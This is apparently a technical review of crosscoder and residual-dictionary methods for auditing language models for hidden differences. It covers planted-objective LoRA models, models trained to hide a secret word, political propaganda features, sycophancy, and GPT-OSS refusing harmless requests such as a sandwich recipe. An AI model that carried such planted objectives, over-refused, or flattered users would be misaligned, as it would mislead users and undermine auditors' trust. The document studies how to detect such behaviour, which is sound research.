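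| Llama | American exceptionalism | Asserts American superiority | No clear effect |
| GPT-OSS | Copyright refusal | Refuses harmless requests, such as a sandwich recipe | Attempts copyrighted text, but mostly invents it |
| GPT-OSS | ChatGPT identity | Identifies itself as ChatGPT | – |
| DeepSeek | CCP alignment | Writes pro-government propaganda | Answers questions about Tiananmen Square more truthfully |

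All five features had an exclusivity score of 5. Jiralerspong and Bricken also steered both models with the two political features from the Llama–Qwen comparison on 30 relevant prompts. Each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. When asked about other countries, the steered models still wrote about the Chinese Communist Party or American greatness, so the features don't represent propaganda or national pride in general.

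Earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect the political features but not the copyright feature, so the copyright feature is better evidence that the method can reveal unknown differences. The CCP feature in DeepSeek is not a fully independent replication, because DeepSeek built that model on a Qwen base model.

These features came from a very long list. In the Llama–Qwen comparison, the numbers fell as follows:

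| Stage | Qwen's section | Llama's section |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved features | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Still active after training | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| Active, with a label that passed a test | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged by Claude as relevant to safety or ideology | 251 | 351 |
| Presented as clear political differences | 4 | 1 |

Most exclusive features do not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only for screening. Even the 602 flagged features were mostly about general safety topics such as violence, hacking and sexual content. The screening also depends heavily on the labels. Claude judged each feature from its ten strongest examples, so a feature that causes harm but activates on innocent-looking text could be discarded before anyone tests it.

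The results also vary between training runs. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five DFCs on this pair, three with different seeds and 5% sections, and two with smaller sections. All five had a CCP feature, four had one for American exceptionalism, and three had one for China's "debt trap" lending. Features for Hong Kong and Taiwan each appeared in two DFCs, and features for Falun Gong, the origins of COVID-19 and the South China Sea each appeared in one.

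Even the CCP result depends on a loose definition of what counts as the same feature. In one run, the label mentions the governments of China and North Korea, and in another it covers authoritarian governments in general. The standard crosscoder's censorship feature, ranked 1,898th, has a similar label, so the DFC's advantage here was putting the feature on a shorter list. The comparison includes only one run of the standard crosscoder, which could have found different features with another seed.

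### Mirror features

A crosscoder sometimes represents one concept twice, with one feature exclusive to model A and another exclusive to model B. These pairs are called *mirror features*. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues noticed them when comparing base models with fine-tuned versions. The two models had almost the same number of exclusive features, and the interpretable ones responded to similar text. Designating some features as shared made the exclusive ones clearer but did not remove this symmetry.

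One possible cause is latent decoupling, which Minder and colleagues found when two models use the same concept on different text. For example, only the fine-tuned model might represent refusal while processing a harmful request. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues produced symmetric exclusive features in artificial data by making concepts active at different times in the two models. Removing chat transcripts from the training text reduced the number of exclusive features by about 20%, but the symmetry remained, so the transcripts were not the main cause.

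The DFC can create mirror features even when both models use a concept at the same time, because each reserved section can learn its own copy. In the Llama–Qwen comparison, both sections had features for hacking instructions, medical misinformation, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety rules. Both models refused such requests in similar ways. An auditor who read only Llama's section could have reported a hacking feature as a difference between the models.

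Mirror features are easier to detect in a DFC than in a standard crosscoder. Each reserved feature's strength depends on only one model, so the auditor can run both models on the same text and correlate the features in model A's section with those in model B's. A high correlation suggests a mirror pair, but a low one does not rule it out because the models may use the concept at different times, so the auditor should also compare labels. Jiralerspong and Bricken found no Llama-exclusive counterpart to Qwen's CCP alignment feature and no Qwen-exclusive counterpart to Llama's American exceptionalism feature, which strengthens the evidence that each concept is specific to one model.

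### Comparing a model with its fine-tuned version

Anthropic's post *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) proposes using the DFC to check each update of a model against the previous version. Its example is the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. But an updated model is often the previous version trained further, and Jiralerspong and Bricken report that mirror features caused problems in their early experiments on such pairs.

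In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) used 36 DFCs and 12 standard crosscoders to compare Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by reinforcement learning to call external tools. Steering with one reserved DFC feature raised the share of prompts on which the trained model named a correct tool by 65 percentage points. A standard crosscoder achieved its best result, a 70-point increase, with 33 features.

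This contrast makes the DFC's advantage look larger than it is. The standard crosscoder already gained 57.5 points with two features, and the uncertainty ranges overlap widely because each test used only 40 prompts. The DFC made the behaviour easier to locate but did not give more control over it.

The reserved section also did not contain the whole difference. When Shportko and colleagues replaced the original model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions, the model named a correct tool on about 7% of prompts, up from zero. They attribute this to knowledge of tools that entered the shared features during joint training. They conclude that the reserved section concentrates the strongest differences, while some of what changed stays in the shared section. An auditor who reads only the reserved features can miss those remaining changes.

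Narrow fine-tuning is harder still, because it may change the activations very little. Suppose the original model's activation is (10, 0) and the fine-tuned model's is (10, 0.5). A crosscoder that reconstructs both as (10, 0) misses the entire difference between the models, (0, 0.5). But that difference is only about 0.1% of the activations' combined squared length, so learning a feature for it would barely reduce the reconstruction error.

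Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore add the difference to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\lVert (h_{\text{ft}} - h_{\text{base}}) - (D_{\text{ft}} - D_{\text{base}})\, z_{\Delta} \big\rVert^2 .$$

Here $z_\Delta$ is the code with the shared features set to zero, so only the other features can account for the difference. The shared features make up 20% of the dictionary and have a higher limit on active features, so they can represent the content common to both models. To bring out weak changes, Kassem and colleagues also have each model answer 100,000 general prompts and run both models on all the answers. The method subtracts one model's activations from the other's, so it cannot compare Llama with Qwen.

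Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten models with narrow fine-tuning, including models trained on false facts, on harmful advice and on hiding a secret word. For each model, they examined the three features most skewed towards the fine-tuned model. Delta-Crosscoder found a feature tied to the trained behaviour in all ten models. Crosscoders with designated shared features found one in six, and standard BatchTopK crosscoders in at most five. Kassem and colleagues say that the DFC does not solve this problem either, but their main comparison does not include the DFC.

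The result was weakest for a model that had learned a preference for cats from number sequences. Steering that model had inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. By default, Kassem and colleagues also trained the crosscoder on the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor would rarely have. They report that leaving it out did not change the results qualitatively.

Delta-Crosscoder passed a check for false alarms. On two identical copies of Llama, the relative decoder norms all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so no feature looked exclusive to one copy. A DFC cannot pass this check, because its reserved features have norms of exactly 0 or 1 even when the models are identical.

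### What two models can tell an auditor

The clearest benefit is a list of candidates that the auditor did not have to think of beforehand, each with a label and a steering direction. An auditor who has found a worrying direction in one model can also use the shared features to look for its counterpart in another. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that makes Llama flatter the user, found the ten shared features closest to it, and combined their Qwen directions into a new one. Steering Qwen with this new direction made it flatter the user in much the same way.

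When a DFC places a feature in one model's section, the other model may still have the concept. Llama can contain information about the Chinese Communist Party's positions without having a direction that works like Qwen's. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Qwen has a direction with no direct linear counterpart in Llama. In fine-tuned pairs, even that claim can be too strong. Kassem and colleagues found that a feature skewed towards a model trained on false baking advice also worked in the original model, which endorsed the false advice when steered with it.

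An auditor who compares only two models can't tell which is the exception, since most other models might also have a copyright refusal feature like the one in GPT-OSS. The auditor also can't tell from the comparison whether a developer trained the behaviour deliberately or the model picked it up from its data.

Before reporting an exclusive feature as a difference between the two models, the auditor should look for a mirror feature in the other model's section and a similar feature in the shared section. The usual checks with other seeds and steering should also come first.

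## Features that the panel fails to rebuild

The residual dictionary of an atlas audit is meant to show what sets the target apart from a whole panel of models, whereas a pairwise crosscoder can contrast the target with only one. Wu and Che describe the dictionary's features as outside the panel "by construction". The construction guarantees something weaker than that, which matters for their most striking result, a group of political features in Qwen.

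### The residual dictionary

The auditor first attaches the target to the frozen atlas, which gives a decoder $D_\star$. Subtracting the atlas reconstruction from the target's activation leaves a remainder $r_\star$, and a small SAE learns to rebuild it:

$$r_\star = h_\star - D_\star z, \qquad z^B = \mathrm{BatchTopK}\big(E^B(r_\star)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_B = \mathrm{FVU}\big(r_\star,\, D^B z^B\big).$$

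$E^B$ and $D^B$ are the encoder and decoder of this *residual dictionary*. The atlas and $D_\star$ stay fixed while the dictionary trains. Wu and Che used 8,192 features for Mistral and Qwen, with 32 active per token, and trained on web text that they had not used to build the atlas.

*Boosting* is a standard machine learning technique that fits a second model to the errors of the first. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies it to SAEs for a single model, without a panel. A residual dictionary therefore always yields features if the first dictionary is imperfect. Whether those features are unique to the target depends on why the atlas missed them.

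### What "by construction" guarantees

Suppose all four panel models and the target represent three concepts as perpendicular directions of length 1. In the training text, one concept occurs on 1,000 tokens, another on 500 and the last on 10. If the atlas has room for only two features, it learns the two common concepts, because leaving out the rare one adds the least error. On the 10 tokens with the rare concept, the target's remainder equals that concept's direction. The residual dictionary learns this direction, and the auditor reports it as absent from the panel, although every panel model has it.

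The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose the atlas has a feature for protests with strength $z$, and the target represents protests as $(z, 0)$. The target also has a concept of its own, a sense of threat, which it adds to every mention of a protest as $(0, 0.5z)$. Its activation is always $(z, 0.5z)$, so the regression gives the protest feature the direction $(1, 0.5)$ and leaves no remainder. The residual dictionary therefore can't recover the target's own concept. The only trace of that concept is in the protest feature's direction, which is about 12% longer than it would otherwise be and is still labelled "protests".

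If the target adds the sense of threat to only half of the mentions of protests, the regression absorbs half of the threat component. With every protest at strength 1, the fitted direction is (1, 0.25), which leaves a remainder of (0, 0.25) where the target adds the threat and (0, −0.25) where it doesn't. Because feature strengths cannot be negative, the residual dictionary may need two features, one of which is active where the target's private concept is absent.

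If the panel has a mechanism that the target lacks, the regression gives that mechanism a short direction and leaves no remainder. An auditor who worries that a target has lost its ability to recognise dangerous requests therefore has to look for weak decoder support rather than a remainder.

The construction therefore guarantees only that a linear function of the panel's code failed to predict this part of the target's activation, not that the panel models lack the feature. The panel models' own remainders are large, with FVU between 0.31 and 0.53, and could easily contain features like the rare concept in the first example.

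### What dictionaries leave out

Research on single models suggests that these remainders consist partly of concepts that a larger dictionary would learn. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained SAEs of increasing size on GPT-2 Small and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Many of these features were finer versions of ones the smaller dictionary already had, and adding them made the reconstruction worse because the dictionary then counted the same content twice. Features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction, because they captured concepts the smaller dictionary had missed.

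A dictionary's reconstruction score gives little indication of how many concepts it misses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations of width 100 from 3,200 known features, most of them rare. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents, enough for every feature, and the correct number of active features. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three, including BatchTopK, recovered only 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

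Wu and Che's atlases use BatchTopK and explain between 47% and 69% of the variance in the panel models. Real activations differ from the artificial ones in many ways, so the recovery rate doesn't apply to the atlases. But the experiment shows that a dictionary can reconstruct activations at least this well and still miss most of the rarer concepts, which would then appear in the remainders of every model that has them.

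Part of the reason may be that some concepts need more than one direction. The days of the week, for example, could lie on a circle. A dictionary can keep lowering its error by covering such a circle with more and more narrow features, which leaves fewer places for rare concepts. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) describes a simulation in which a single common concept of this kind took up so much room that a dictionary with 100 million places learned only 3 million concepts. The paper leaves open whether this happens in real dictionaries. In its experiments on artificial shapes, SAEs soon stopped adding features to a shape when its points varied in strength as well as in position.

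Other parts of the remainder may not consist of missing features. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the errors of existing SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted linear maps from the models' activations to each SAE's errors. The maps predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the errors, depending on the SAE.

In the middle layers, the predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the rest stayed about the same size. If that trend continues, even a very large dictionary would leave some error. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so the error is systematic.

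Engels and colleagues then did the equivalent of an atlas audit on a single model. They took the error of a 16,000-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 9B and trained one new SAE on its predictable part and another on the rest. The new SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained in the predictable part and 59% in the rest. Descriptions of the features from the predictable part were about five percentage points better at predicting when those features would fire than descriptions of the features from the rest. A dictionary trained on another dictionary's error can therefore reconstruct a good share of it even when only one model is involved.

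The closest precedent for the Qwen case is also a single-model study. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, trained an SAE for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on educational web text. They then trained a second dictionary of 1,024 features on its errors, using only specialised text. They repeated this with an existing SAE for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Specialised text | Model | Variance explained by the SAE | With the second dictionary |
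|---|---|---|---|
| UN debates | Qwen | 0.693 | 0.774 |
| UN debates | Llama | 0.668 | 0.756 |
| Chemistry | Qwen | 0.571 | 0.716 |
| Chemistry | Llama | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| Russian | Qwen | 0.455 | 0.725 |
| Russian | Llama | 0.657 | 0.713 |

The second dictionary for UN debates learned features for diplomatic terms, policy frameworks and peacekeeping. The first dictionaries probably lacked these features because their training data contained too little diplomatic language. An auditor who found them in Qwen's remainder might mistake them for a sign of unusual political training, but they cannot reflect a difference between Qwen and other models, because the first dictionary was trained only on Qwen. The gain on UN debates was also slightly larger for Llama than for Qwen.

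Clear labels don't help distinguish the two explanations. In the chemistry experiment, features from the second dictionary were easier to describe than a sample from the original SAE. They scored an average of 0.75, compared with 0.67, on a test of whether a label predicts which passages activate the feature. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs scored nearly as well as normal ones on interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90) even when their directions had to stay close to random starting values.

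### Attaching Mistral and Qwen

Wu and Che use the size of the remainder as a measurement in its own right. Each of their two targets is a panel member in the atlas that leaves out the other, so they can compare a model's scores inside and outside the panel. The last column gives the increase in the model's prediction loss, in nats, when the reconstruction replaces the real activation:

| Model | Role | FVU | Increase in loss |
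|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Panel member, Atlas B | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Mistral | Held out, Atlas A | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| Qwen | Panel member, Atlas A | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Qwen | Held out, Atlas B | 0.73 | 1.04 |

An increase of 1.04 nats means the probability of the correct next token falls, on a geometric average, to about a third of its previous value. For Mistral, it falls only to about three quarters. The KL divergence from the original predictions also differs between the two held-out models. For Mistral it is 0.43, about the same as the 0.44 for OLMo, a panel member. For Qwen it is 1.25, roughly seven times the 0.18 measured when Qwen is in the panel.

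Wu and Che argue that the jump must result from excluding Qwen from the panel, rather than from the atlas method fitting Qwen badly, because Qwen's predictions are well preserved when it belongs to the panel. The gap is more than 15 times the standard deviation across three training seeds, which rules out chance variation between runs. They conclude that attachment error measures how much of a target lies outside the panel's coverage.

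The comparison shows that excluding a model from the panel matters, but exclusion changes the encoder's input as well as the list of concepts the atlas covers. The encoder receives activations only from panel members.

The panel can fail to rebuild a held-out target's feature because the models disagree about particular tokens, even when they share the concept. Suppose the target and the panel share a concept of sarcasm, but the target also detects sarcasm on 20 tokens where the panel models don't. The encoder can activate the sarcasm feature on those tokens if the target belongs to the panel. If the target is held out, the feature stays inactive there and the error rises, even though the dictionary has the right feature and label.

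This effect can be large. When Ognev and colleagues gave an attached Gemma its own encoder, they closed most of the gap left by decoder-only attachment, even though the dictionary's features stayed the same. Some of the improvement could come from the new encoder using existing features in new ways, but the gap clearly did not measure only missing concepts.

The decoders are also fitted differently, since only the held-out model's decoder comes from ridge regression. Wu and Che did refit the panel members' decoders the same way to compare their support profiles. If they also reported the reconstruction errors of those refitted decoders, readers could see how much of the gap comes from the regression.

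#### More variance or more important variance?

The coverage argument does not easily explain one result in the table. Exclusion raises FVU, the share of variance lost, by 0.24 for Mistral and 0.20 for Qwen. Yet it further increases Qwen's prediction loss by 0.99 nats, about five times the 0.19 for Mistral.

So the atlas loses a part of Qwen that Qwen's later layers depend on, although that part is not unusually large. It could consist of distinctive concepts, or of the few dimensions with extremely large values that Wu and Che found hardest to reconstruct, especially in Qwen. An error in such a dimension could disturb every later prediction, regardless of topic. An auditor could test the second possibility by restoring the true values in those dimensions only and measuring the KL divergence again. If the divergence fell most of the way from 1.25 to 0.18, the auditor could learn little about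 Qwen's concepts from the gap.

Most of the variance that the panel fails to explain, which is what a residual dictionary trains on, would probably remain even if the target model had been in the panel. Qwen's fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0.53 as a panel member, about 73% of its held-out value. For Mistral, the share is 59%. These comparisons are rough because the two atlases have different panels.

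The scores also depend on how the error is averaged. In the experiments with planted objectives, Wu and Che attached a lightly fine-tuned copy of Mistral to the same Atlas A and report an FVU of 0.117, a fifth of the 0.59 in their main table. They don't explain the difference, but they calculated FVU for each dimension in the main table and may have pooled all dimensions before dividing to get the lower figure.

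The choice of formula can change the error score substantially. Suppose one dimension has a variance of 100 and an error of 5, and another has a variance of 1 and an error of 0.6. Scoring them separately gives 0.05 and 0.60, which average 0.325, while pooling them gives 5.6/101, or about 0.055. On the pooled scale, an attached Mistral at 0.117 would look no worse than the panel members, whose training loss averaged about 0.15 each in Atlas A. A report that uses attachment error as evidence therefore has to state the formula.

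### Political features in Qwen's remainder

Wu and Che trained a residual dictionary for each target and looked for political content. Using the same political and neutral answers as for the atlas features, they ranked the residual features by how much more active they were on the political ones. These were the themes of the top features:

| Target | Themes in the residual dictionary |
|---|---|
| Mistral | Denying protest permits in the name of public order; treating surveillance as counter-terrorism; sanctions as diplomatic pressure |
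| Qwen | Emergency powers; suspending media during unrest; claims of election irregularities; law-and-order arguments that give less weight to individual rights |

Ranking features by political contrast will put political features at the top for any model that has them. Mistral's list shows that a political cluster in the remainder is not unique to Qwen, and the UN debates experiment shows that such a cluster can appear without a second model. The claim about Qwen therefore depends on the slant of its features, which Wu and Che only summarize. They withhold the example texts to protect collaborators and avoid circulating sensitive prompts, so outside readers can't compare the Qwen and Mistral clusters.

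Qwen's dictionary has 6,723 features that remain active after training, and Mistral's has 2,939. This difference could come from the training data, even if the two remainders were equally rich. Qwen's dictionary was trained on 2 million different token positions, while Mistral's was trained on 870,000 positions repeated six times, and more varied text could keep more features active.

#### Steering Qwen away from the cluster

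To test whether the cluster affects behaviour, Wu and Che combined the directions of the six most contrastive features, weighted by their average strength, and pushed Qwen's activations away from the result at every step of writing. They scored two sets of prompts:

| Measure | Before | At the strongest push |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals on politically sensitive prompts | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Answers on social issues framed around law and order | 1.00 | 0.42 |

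Both rates fell, and the refusal rate fell steadily as the push grew. Answers to 100 unrelated prompts about mathematics, code, recipes and weather were essentially unaffected. Applying the push only while Qwen processed the prompt had no effect, even at four times the strength, so the direction matters while Qwen generates its answer.

This is reasonable evidence that the direction influences how Qwen writes about politics, but much weaker evidence that the influence comes from something the panel lacks. A direction from the remainder still overlaps with atlas features, although Wu and Che list freedom from interference by the atlas as an advantage. Regression makes the remainder roughly uncorrelated with the *strengths* of the atlas features, but not perpendicular to their *directions*. The atlas has 65,536 directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions, so a push along any direction from the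 remainder is also a push along many atlas directions. Some of the effect may therefore pass through ordinary shared features for refusal or public order.

The control prompts show that Qwen can still write a recipe, but not that the effect depends on this particular direction. A random direction of the same length might also make political answers less uniform without affecting easy tasks. The scoring could hide this, because the refusal measure is based on certain patterns in the text, so a vague or confused answer that avoids them would count as a success. Wu and Che acknowledge that similar interventions in their other experiments can make answers generic. An automated rubric scored both measures, without human ratings to check it.

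Each measure covers 1,000 answers, but from only 20 prompts with 50 samples each. If the answers to one prompt mostly agree, the sample is closer to 20 independent observations than to 1,000. The 95% margin around the refusal rate of 0.64 would then be about 21 percentage points instead of 3. The rate is still clearly below 1.00, though the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

The starting rates of 1.00 also limit the experiment. Wu and Che found no political prompts in their set on which Qwen was initially neutral, so the experiment could not show whether pushing in the opposite direction adds the framing. Nor do they report how Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo answer the same prompts. If those models refused most of them too, the behaviour would be common to the group, whatever the residual dictionary contained.

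Separate work gives some reason to expect distinctive political features in Qwen. Jiralerspong and Bricken used a crosscoder to find one about the Chinese Communist Party in a later Qwen model. But Wu and Che's cluster concerns emergency powers and public order in general, so the two findings support each other only loosely.

### The choice of panel

Wu and Che call the Qwen result "panel-relative". All four models in Atlas B's panel come from Western developers, and Wu and Che note that a panel with models closer to Qwen's background might learn the same framing as a shared feature. The cluster would then disappear from the remainder without any change in Qwen. An auditor who reported the cluster as an abnormality would therefore partly be describing the choice of panel models.

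The same dependence can hide a fault that the panel models share. Suppose every panel model flatters its users, and the atlas learns a feature for flattery. If a new target flatters users in the same way, that feature will have strong support in the target's decoder, and the flattery won't appear in the remainder. The audit would correctly find that the behaviour is typical of the group, but a reader could wrongly conclude that it is safe.

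Wu and Che propose building the panel from models that have already passed safety reviews. An atlas feature would then point to a mechanism that reviewers have seen before, while a residual feature would deserve priority for review without counting as unsafe. This makes the panel easier to interpret, but it helps only as far as the earlier reviews were sound. A hidden fault that all the approved models inherited from similar training data would still look normal.

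A larger panel is not always better either. Adding a model makes it more likely that some panel member shares a given feature of the target, so fewer of the target's features will seem unusual. But the atlas must also cover the new model's concepts with the same number of places. If it drops some rare shared concepts to make room, those concepts move into every model's remainder.

### Controls that would settle the question

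The most informative missing control is a residual dictionary for each panel member, trained with the same number of features on the same amount of text. If Llama's remainder under Atlas B yields a similar cluster about emergency powers and public order, then the atlas missed that cluster, and it isn't evidence of anything specific to Qwen. The encoder receives Llama's activations but not Qwen's, so a fairer control would hold out each of the five models in turn. That requires three more atlases, and would also show whether a KL divergence of 1.25 is unusual for a held-out model. Two held-out models are too few to tell whether Qwen or Mistral is the exception.

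An easier control uses Atlas A, which already exists and has Qwen in its panel. The auditor could train a residual dictionary for Qwen on that atlas and look for the political cluster. If the cluster were still present, Qwen's exclusion from the panel could not explain it. If it were gone, that would support Wu and Che's reading, although the encoder's access to Qwen could also explain the change.

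The auditor can also test a single residual feature without training anything. Latent scaling, the test that Minder and colleagues devised, looks for the same direction in both models, so it doesn't work for Qwen and Llama. But the auditor can ask whether a panel model's remainder changes along with the feature's strength. Let $f(x)$ be the strength of Qwen's residual feature on token $x$, and $r_m(x)$ the remainder of panel model $m$ after subtracting its average. The score

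$$s_m = \frac{\big\lVert \sum_x f(x)\, r_m(x) \big\rVert^2}{\sum_x f(x)^2 \; \sum_x \lVert r_m(x) \rVert^2},$$

with sums over the tokens where the feature is active, is the share of model $m$'s remainder that a single direction with strength $f$ can explain.

Suppose the feature has strength 1 on two tokens. If Llama's remainders on those tokens are (0, 2) and (0, 2), the score is 1, and Llama probably has a counterpart that the atlas missed. If the remainders are (0, 2) and (0, −2), the score is 0. Real scores would fall in between, so the auditor would compare them with Qwen's own score and with scores for randomly shuffled strengths. A low score in every panel model would be the best evidence that the feature is unusual, though a counterpart could still be in the part that the atlas rebuilds.

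Changes to the atlas itself can identify other causes:

| Change | If the residual feature disappears |
|---|---|
| More features in the atlas | The original dictionary was too small |
| Another training seed | The original atlas missed it by chance |
| Political and chat text added to the training data | The original text contained too little of the topic |
| Another Chinese developer's model added to the panel | The feature is probably not peculiar to Qwen |

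Some features are probably missing by chance, since Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained from different seeds share only a minority of their features. Chance is a less likely explanation for the absence of the whole political cluster. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, the features that appear with some seeds but not others mostly respond to rare surface patterns in text, whereas Wu and Che's cluster has several features on related themes. The lack of political text in the atlas's training data is the more serious alternative explanation, given the results on UN debates.

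The matching controls for the steering result are random residual directions of the same length, the same procedure applied to Mistral's political cluster, and the panel models' own answers to the 20 prompts. The last control needs no access to activations, and an auditor should probably run it before training any dictionary, because it shows directly whether Qwen's behaviour differs from the panel's.

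## Tests on models with planted objectives

Only Qwen's developers know what political training the model received, so outsiders cannot verify an audit of its political features. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a hidden behaviour into a model themselves and checking whether an audit finds it. Wu and Che used such a test to compare their atlas with an SAE and a pairwise crosscoder. Other groups have used one to compare SAEs with simpler tools, such as better prompts.

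### Wu and Che's comparison

Wu and Che trained three LoRAs for Mistral and three for Qwen, one for each planted objective. The first objective is to promote Lunaria Mousse, a fictional dessert. The second is to argue for epicycles, the small circles Ptolemy used to explain the motion of the planets. The third is to bring up the Flying Spaghetti Monster, the deity of a parody religion. The altered models expressed the planted objective in every answer to the audit prompts and in no answer to the benign control prompts.

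The audit of each altered model had four steps:

1. Attach the altered model to the frozen atlas, using only neutral text.
2. Collect 360 transcripts of the model answering audit and control prompts.
3. Train a residual dictionary on the transcripts, with 4,096 features and 16 active per token.
4. Rank the features by how much more active they are on the audit answers than on the control answers.

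In the dessert audit, the text that activated the top features most strongly included "Consider Lunaria Mousse" and "signature mousse cakes".

For Mistral, Wu and Che also trained an SAE and a crosscoder with the same number of features as the residual dictionary. The crosscoder paired each altered Mistral with Llama. The ratio in the last column is how many times more active a feature is on audit answers than on control answers:

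| Tool | Training for each target | Average rank of the best objective-related feature | Median ratio, top six features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 400 million tokens | 12 ± 6 | 9.7 |
| Pairwise crosscoder | 400 million tokens | 9 ± 5 | 10.7 |
| Atlas with residual dictionary | 52,622 tokens for the decoder, 360 transcripts for the dictionary | 1 ± 0 | 8.5 |

The ranks are averages over the three objectives, and the ± values are standard deviations across training runs. The atlas has six runs, three for each model, so an average of exactly 1 means the objective ranked first in all 18 combinations of run and objective. The SAE and the crosscoder have three runs each, too few to tell whether one is better than the other.

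### What a rank of 9 or 12 means

A feature ranked 12th out of 4,096 is in the top 0.3%. An auditor who read the 20 features with the strongest contrast would, on average, reach the planted objective with any of the three tools. The failure Wu and Che report for both baselines is only that neither ranks the objective first. The standard crosscoder did much worse in Jiralerspong and Bricken's comparison of Llama and Qwen, where it ranked its censorship feature 1,898th.

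The ranks also depend on which features count as objective-related, and Wu and Che don't explain how they decided. A feature for desserts in general might or might not count, and the choice could move a tool's rank by several places.

Another problem is that the audit answers and control answers may differ in some way unrelated to the objective, such as their topics. The SAE's best objective-related feature has an average rank of 12, so it is usually outside the top six. Yet the top six have a median activation ratio of 9.7, higher than the atlas's 8.5. If these are the first six features in the ranking, then features unrelated to the objective distinguish the two sets of answers very well.

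If the audit prompts ask for dessert ideas and the control prompts ask about gardening, an ordinary dessert feature would have a high ratio with or without the LoRA. Wu and Che describe the control prompts as matched but don't say whether they cover the same topics as the audit prompts. Repeating the ranking on the original Mistral would show how much of the contrast comes from the prompts.

### Differences between the atlas and the baselines

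The most important difference is the training text. Wu and Che trained the residual dictionary on the same answers they then searched for the objective. For the dessert audit of Mistral, they used 17,056 token positions, 59% of them from answers to audit prompts. They don't say what text they used for the baselines, but it was probably not the same transcripts, because reaching 400 million tokens would mean repeating those 17,056 positions more than 23,000 times.

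Wu and Che attribute their result to the atlas, which removes common vocabulary and chat formatting and so leaves the small dictionary free to represent the planted objective. This is plausible, but the choice of training text might be enough to explain the result. The objective appeared constantly in the text used to train the residual dictionary. If the baselines were trained on general web text, that text may have contained almost no examples of it. Training an SAE directly on Mistral's activations for the same 360 transcripts, without an atlas, would separate the two explanations, but Wu and Che don't report doing this.

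The dictionaries have 4,096 features each, but they also differ in how much they have to reconstruct. The SAE has to reconstruct the whole activation with 16 features per token, while the residual dictionary only has to reconstruct what remains after an atlas of 65,536 features has accounted for most of it. Counting both dictionaries, the atlas method has 17 times as many features as the SAE. The crosscoder has to cover two models with its 4,096 features, whereas Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoders have 131,072.

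Pairing the altered Mistral with Llama puts the crosscoder at a further disadvantage, because the planted objective is only one of many differences between the two models. If the altered Mistral were paired with the original, the LoRA would be the only difference. A standard crosscoder might still miss it, but Kassem and colleagues designed their Delta-Crosscoder for this kind of comparison. The Llama pairing is realistic for some audits, since an outside auditor may not have the original model. But the original Mistral is public, so the Llama pairing isn't the strongest alternative to an atlas here.

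Wu and Che did not train the baselines for Qwen because of the cost. The atlas result for Qwen is impressive in one respect. Atlas B reconstructs Qwen poorly, so the residual dictionary had to separate the objective from much of Qwen's ordinary content. But without baselines, we don't know whether this would have been harder with an SAE or a crosscoder.

Training an atlas takes fewer tokens than training separate SAEs, though the saving is smaller than the table suggests. An atlas requires running 150 million tokens through each of four models, or 600 million in total, while just two SAEs at 400 million tokens each would take 800 million. However, an auditor doesn't necessarily need a new SAE for each altered copy of Mistral, because an SAE for the original may work on all of them.

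### The audit prompts reveal the answer

The altered models expressed their objectives in every answer to an audit prompt, so an auditor could learn about Lunaria Mousse by reading a few transcripts. Whoever wrote the prompts also had to know the objective. The experiment therefore tests whether a tool can locate the internal direction behind a known behaviour, not whether it can discover an unknown behaviour.

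Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this problem the *elicitation confounder*. If prompts alone reveal a behaviour, success with an interpretability tool may owe nothing to the tool. They put a limit on how much a tool can add. Suppose an auditor has some transcripts and the model's own explanation of its behaviour, and has to predict the model's yes-or-no answer to a new prompt. If $A_0$ is the best accuracy that anyone could achieve with this evidence, and $A_1$ is the best accuracy with the tool's output as well, then

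$$A_1 - A_0 \le \sqrt{I/2} .$$

The term $I$ is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information about the answer the tool's output adds to what the auditor already has. If $I$ is 0.02 nats, the tool can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. If the transcripts already determine the answer, $I$ is zero and the tool can't help.

The matching baseline for Wu and Che's experiment is to give a language model the same 360 transcripts and ask it to name the objective. It would probably succeed every time. A harder test would use only general prompts that don't bring out the objective, and check whether any feature still indicates it.

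### Suppressing the objective

Wu and Che also tested whether the features cause the behaviour. They pushed each model away from its six most contrastive residual features, as in the Qwen experiment on political framing. The rates below are averages over the three objectives and both models:

| Strength of the push | Answers that express the objective |
|---|---|
| None | 1.000 |
| −14 | 0.588 |
| −15 | 0.050 |
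| −16 | 0.000 |

Applying the push only to the prompt had no effect, even at −64. The objective never appeared in the control answers at any strength.

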